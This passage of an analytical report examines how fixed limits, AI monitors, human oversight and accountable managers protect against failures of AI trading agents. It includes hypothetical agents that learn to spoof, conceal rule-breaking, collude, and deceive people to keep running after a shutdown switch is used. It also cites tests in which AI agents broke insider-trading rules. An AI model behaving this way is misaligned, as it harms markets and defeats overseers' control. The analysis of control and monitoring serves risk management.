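Switching off AI trading systems also reduces liquidity, because it removes buyers as well as sellers, and people who still have to sell that day get a worse price. Suppose buyers have placed £100 million of orders, spread evenly over the first 1% below the market price, and AI systems placed £70 million of them. A pension fund that sells £30 million of shares lowers the price by 0.3%. Once the switch cancels the AI orders, the same sale uses up all the remaining orders and lowers the price by 1%. The market lost its buyers in this way in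 2010, without any central switch.

A full trading halt avoids that problem because nobody can trade at a terrible price, although people who need cash have to wait. Limiting how fast AI systems may sell, while leaving them free to buy, would keep more orders in the market. But it would also discourage market makers from buying, because they would worry about being unable to resell quickly. Either measure seems a better starting point than a switch that stops only AI.

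### Could AI make markets calmer?

People panic, follow crowds and sell at the bottom, so replacing some of them with machines might make crashes rarer. For example, if Val had £300 million and bought when the share had fallen by 5%, it could buy everything the next three banks sold, and the other five would never reach their limits. This works only if Val's own loss limit doesn't force it to sell while the price is still falling.

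Some experimental evidence supports this hope. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), by the Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, repeats classic experiments on herding with language models in place of people. In such experiments, each trader gets a private hint about an asset's value and can see what earlier traders did. The models relied mainly on their own hints and followed the crowd less than people had. When the researchers explicitly told them to maximise profit, the models could be induced to herd in situations where following others was rational.

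The experiment tests imitation, which is one cause of herding, but the ten banks would have sold even if none of them could see the others. In the laboratory, the researchers also gave the models different hints. If ten banks buy the same news service and use the same language model to read it, they will all get the same hint and independently make the same decision.

Hall accepts that AI systems could be as diverse as human traders if they learned from different data, had different settings and aimed at profits over different periods. Hall thinks it quite possible that AI will at first make markets more diverse and resilient, but expects this to fade once firms settle on the same best set-up.

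## Whether the three answers cover each other's gaps

A firm can use AI monitors, human oversight and named-person rules together, on top of its fixed limits. This is the usual reply to the objections against them, and for some failures each will catch what the others miss. But the three depend on each other, and a single cause can make all three fail at once.

Engineers call the use of several overlapping safeguards defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares the safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but an accident gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up. The paper favours this approach over relying on one excellent safeguard, because no single technique for making AI safe is reliable enough. No single safeguard is reliable enough in trading either, so the value of combining them depends on how often they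 all fail together.

### Speed, judgement and motive

Each answer has something the others lack. An AI monitor is fast enough to look at every order, and people can judge cases that no rule covers. Zetzsche, Arner and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, point out that lawmakers deliberately use words like "fair" and "reasonable" so that laws can adapt as the world changes. They expected an AI compliance officer to misjudge such words and misreport as a result. Language models have since become much better at discussing what is reasonable, but a firm still needs someone with the authority to decide. Making a named person responsible gives that person a reason to keep the system under control, because they have something to lose if it fails.

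Suppose a London bank's market-making agent has learned to spoof. One of the monitor's 200 overnight alerts flags the agent's pattern of cancelled orders. An analyst spends two days on the case and finds no legitimate explanation. The agent earns £5 million a year, but the head of trading switches it off because leaving it on could end her career. The monitor couldn't have determined what the orders were for, the analyst couldn't have searched millions of orders, and the head of trading might have ignored the problem if she had nothing at stake.

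### Three links in a chain

The head of trading acted because the analyst reported the case, and the analyst looked at it because the monitor raised an alert. Suppose the monitor flags 80% of spoofing, the analyst recognises 70% of what it flags, and the manager acts on 90% of what the analyst reports. The bank then stops

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 50%

of the spoofing. If each of them could find and stop the spoofing alone, and they failed independently, they would miss only 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.6%. People who say that the three answers cover each other's gaps usually have the second calculation in mind, but for spoofing the first is closer to how a bank works.

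FMSB says that accountable people need alerts, ways to intervene and enough information to act in time, but much of that comes from models that the manager's own staff bought and tuned. Suppose the analysts can't keep up with 200 alerts a day, so the bank raises the monitor's threshold to cut them to 50. The monitor now flags 50% of spoofing instead of 80%. With more time for each alert, the analysts recognise 90% of the flagged cases, but the bank still stops only about 40% of the spoofing. The manager sees fewer alerts in her monthly report and may conclude that the agent has improved.

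Dependence between the safeguards can also help. If the manager fears a penalty, she might pay for a better monitor and more analysts. Raising their rates to 95% and 90% would let the bank stop 77% of the spoofing. A named person may therefore do more good by improving the other safeguards than by serving as the last one.

However, Zetzsche and colleagues warn that making managers individually responsible may lead them to pay less attention to what their colleagues are doing. Collective responsibility would make them watch each other more closely, but it might also deter good people from taking the job. As a compromise, Zetzsche and colleagues suggest that managers share a few core duties in addition to their individual ones.

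### What each answer does about six failures

The table assumes that the firm runs each safeguard reasonably well. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

| Failure | Fixed limits | AI monitor | Human oversight | Named person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model error, such as a signal that flips | Partial: they cap the position and the loss | Weak: it can't tell error from insight | Partial: people can stop the system on suspicion | Partial: can choose a simpler model |
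| Learned spoofing | Weak: each order looks ordinary | Good: it can find the pattern afterwards, with many false alarms | Partial: people have days to investigate, but need an alert | Partial: can require tests for it before release |
| Concealed rule-breaking | Weak: they stop only trades on a banned list | Partial: it needs the agent's messages | Weak: people often read the agent's own account | Partial: can insist on independent records |
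| Runaway orders | Good: they block orders immediately | Weak: it adds little to working limits | Partial: people are slow to stop it, but can clean up | Good: can make sure the limits work |
| Collusion | Weak: the orders are modest | Weak: it sees only one firm | Weak: people see steady profits | Weak: may find no broken rule |
| Selling in unison | Harmful at times: loss limits can trigger sales | Weak: each sale follows the rules | Weak: holding on could cost the firm more | Weak: selling is prudent for the firm |

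The case for combining safeguards is strongest for runaway orders. Limits act quickly, people deal with the unwanted shares, and a named person has a reason to check that the limits are connected. For spoofing, the monitor and the analysts catch much of what the limits miss.

All three answers are weak against collusion and selling in unison, so they do little to cover each other's gaps there. Each operates inside one firm, and a bank that added more monitors, supervisors and responsible managers would still see only its own orders.

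### When one cause defeats all three

Everyone recommends layers of protection and nobody says what a layer is worth, complains *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). If the layers fail independently, the answer is simple multiplication. Three safeguards that each miss 10% of bad events will all miss the same event

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

of the time. Out of 1,000 bad events, one gets through.

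Now suppose that in 5% of bad events a common cause defeats all three. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, treats the same problem for two safety barriers. With three, the share of events that get through is

c + (1 − c)q³

where c is the share of events in which the common cause strikes, and q is the share of the remaining events that each safeguard misses on its own. If each safeguard still misses 10% of all events, q is about 5.3%. The total is then 5.01%, so about 50 of the 1,000 events get through instead of one.

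If three safeguards each miss 10% of events and fail independently, one event in 1,000 gets past all three. A common cause that makes all three fail in even one event in 1,000 would roughly double that number. A firm that tests its safeguards one at a time can't tell whether they fail independently, because each misses 10% either way.

The calculation also shows that money is best spent on reducing the weakness the safeguards share. Halving the number of events they all miss because of it would cut the total to about 2.5%. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would leave the total at 5.00%, as would halving the number of events that each safeguard misses on its own.

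The 5% figure is invented, and a firm's real figure could be much lower or higher. The calculation also holds only if each safeguard can stop a bad event alone, so it overstates the protection when the safeguards form a chain.

### Common causes on a trading desk

Bad data can weaken several controls at once. In Citigroup's $444 billion mistake, an outage in a single price feed undermined both the trader's check of the order's size and the automatic warning about it.

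An accurate price can still mislead the AI monitor, the human supervisor and the responsible manager at the same time. FMSB describes a reinforcement learning agent that treats short-term price movements as signals without detecting that its own trading causes them. Suppose it buys bonds, pushes the price from £100 to £102, and then buys more because the price has risen. The monitor records an agent buying in a rising market, and the supervisor and manager see a profit, but all three are relying on a price that the agent has moved. A limit on the number of bonds would still work because it doesn't depend on the price.

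A shared vendor is another common cause of failure. Members of the AI Consortium said in February 2026 that firms may have little control over vendors' updates, which often come at short notice. If the trading agent, its monitor and the tool that summarises alerts for the manager all use the same language model, one bad update could make all three worse at once. An outage might do less harm because it would stop the agent as well as the monitor, but the firm would still have to manage its open positions.

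Using several vendors helps, but it doesn't guarantee independent errors. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested programs that people had written independently from the same specification, and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) attributes this to people with similar training making similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. It reports that other researchers repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using 23 different models, and again found that the failures overlapped substantially. A study described in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) found that safeguards around a language model tended to miss the same attacks, mostly because some attacks were harder for all of them to catch.

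Profit is probably the common cause of failure that is hardest to remove. Suppose an agent earns 40% of its desk's income. The people who tune the monitor hear complaints about every false alarm, the supervisor doesn't want to be the one who stopped the agent, and the manager's bonus depends on the agent too. Even if a bank uses two data feeds and three vendors, everyone involved may still be paid from the same bonus pool. Pressure to adopt AI quickly has a similar effect. The AI Consortium's members thought this pressure could make it hard for smaller firms to develop governance and skills in time.

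*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* recommends that safety barriers measure different things and use different technology and power sources. A bank could do something similar by putting the kill switch on a separate system, giving its monitor the exchange's order records, and having surveillance staff report to the head of risk. Reporting to the head of risk would reduce the influence of profit on surveillance staff but not remove it, because the head of risk works for the same bank.

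### What the combined proposals put first

Several published proposals combine the three answers, but they start in different places.

Zetzsche and colleagues start with accountability. They call their approach "putting the human in the loop", although the human they mean is a responsible manager who might never approve a trade. Due diligence, explanations and review committees support that manager.

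They also identify two cases in which their approach could fail. In the first, a self-learning system encounters unexpected data and its developers lose control of it. For this case, they want every firm to have an off switch and a plan for working without the AI, such as trading manually. In the second, the system is clever enough to deceive people and keep running after someone uses the switch. They propose severe penalties for developers, but these would do little to stop a system that was already running. A better response is to put the switch outside the AI, at the gateway that passes its orders to the market. The AI could then keep running, but it couldn't trade through the firm.

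FMSB starts with that gateway and the limits applied there, and it says their independence matters more as the AI gets more autonomy. Of all the proposed safeguards, these limits depend least on the others, since they work even if the monitor is wrong and the supervisor is away. But someone still has to set them, and they don't stop spoofing.

*The Agentic Regulator* also starts with automatic controls, but it would put many of them, including AI agents, right beside the trading model. FMSB regards AI in the control layer as a possible source of new risk. They disagree partly because they consider different failures, since ordinary code is enough to catch an oversized order but not a disguised spoofer. The paper proposes giving its independent control blocks their own logic and data, which would make them less likely to fail for the same reason as the trading model. This independence is harder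 to achieve when a block runs in the same software environment as the model it monitors.

Gong would first have people approve the actions with the highest impact. How much a firm delegates to an agent should depend on a decision's importance, whether the firm can reverse it, and its legal consequences. Gong adds records of the agent's data and instructions, a variety of models, limits on exposure and an emergency shutdown. Regulators may also need AI of their own.

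This is sensible for a £50 million purchase, but a firm that judged each order separately would miss spoofing. A fake order is small, and the agent cancels it within seconds, so it looks like one of the most reversible actions an agent can take. The firm would have to assess the agent's whole strategy instead.

For a firm that can't do everything at once, FMSB's starting point looks safest because a position limit protects the firm from the first day, before the monitor has learned anything or a manager has understood the model. Over a longer period, there is a stronger case for putting accountability first, because limits become less effective when nobody has a reason to maintain them. Human review is a poor starting point for a fast system because people can check only a small part of what the system does.

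### Evidence for the combination

Citigroup's mistake is the best evidence that different safeguards can complement each other. Automatic controls blocked most of the basket, and the trader then cancelled what was left. Neither would have done as well alone. But the automatic controls were fixed limits, and no AI monitor was involved.

Experiments with AI are less encouraging. In the TradeGauntlet simulations, three detectors together caught no more spoofing than the best one alone and raised more false alarms. In the insider-trading tests, teams of three AI agents broke the rules more often than single agents. These agents weren't designed to supervise each other, but the result is a reason not to assume that adding participants increases control.

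None of the four proposals includes a test of its full combination of safeguards. Zetzsche and colleagues make a legal argument, and FMSB reports practitioners' views. *The Agentic Regulator* assembles parts from earlier experiments. Gong includes an empirical study, but it measures how the share prices of 31 companies reacted to news about AI agents, not whether the safeguards work.

A bank could run a basic test itself by planting 100 bad events in a copy of its trading system, with the monitor and the supervisors working as usual, and counting how many get past everything. A hundred events are enough to distinguish a 5% miss rate from a 0.1% miss rate. At 5%, the bank would expect about five misses and have only a 0.6% chance of seeing none. At 0.1%, it would probably see none.

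The bank would have to include the common causes in the test. If the price feed works perfectly throughout, the bank won't learn what happens when it fails. According to the AI Consortium's minutes, members in June 2026 wanted firms to test an AI system as a whole as well as its parts, since suppliers can update the parts separately. They also suggested wargames with unexpected data.

Such a test would measure speed and some judgement, but it would show little about motive. People know that an exercise won't cost them their bonus, and the bank can't switch a manager's fear of a penalty on and off from one day to the next. The bank also couldn't test for collusion or selling in unison on its own. The consortium's members noted that some errors spread slowly between firms and may become visible only when someone compares the firms. That comparison would take a regulator or an exercise that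 many banks join.
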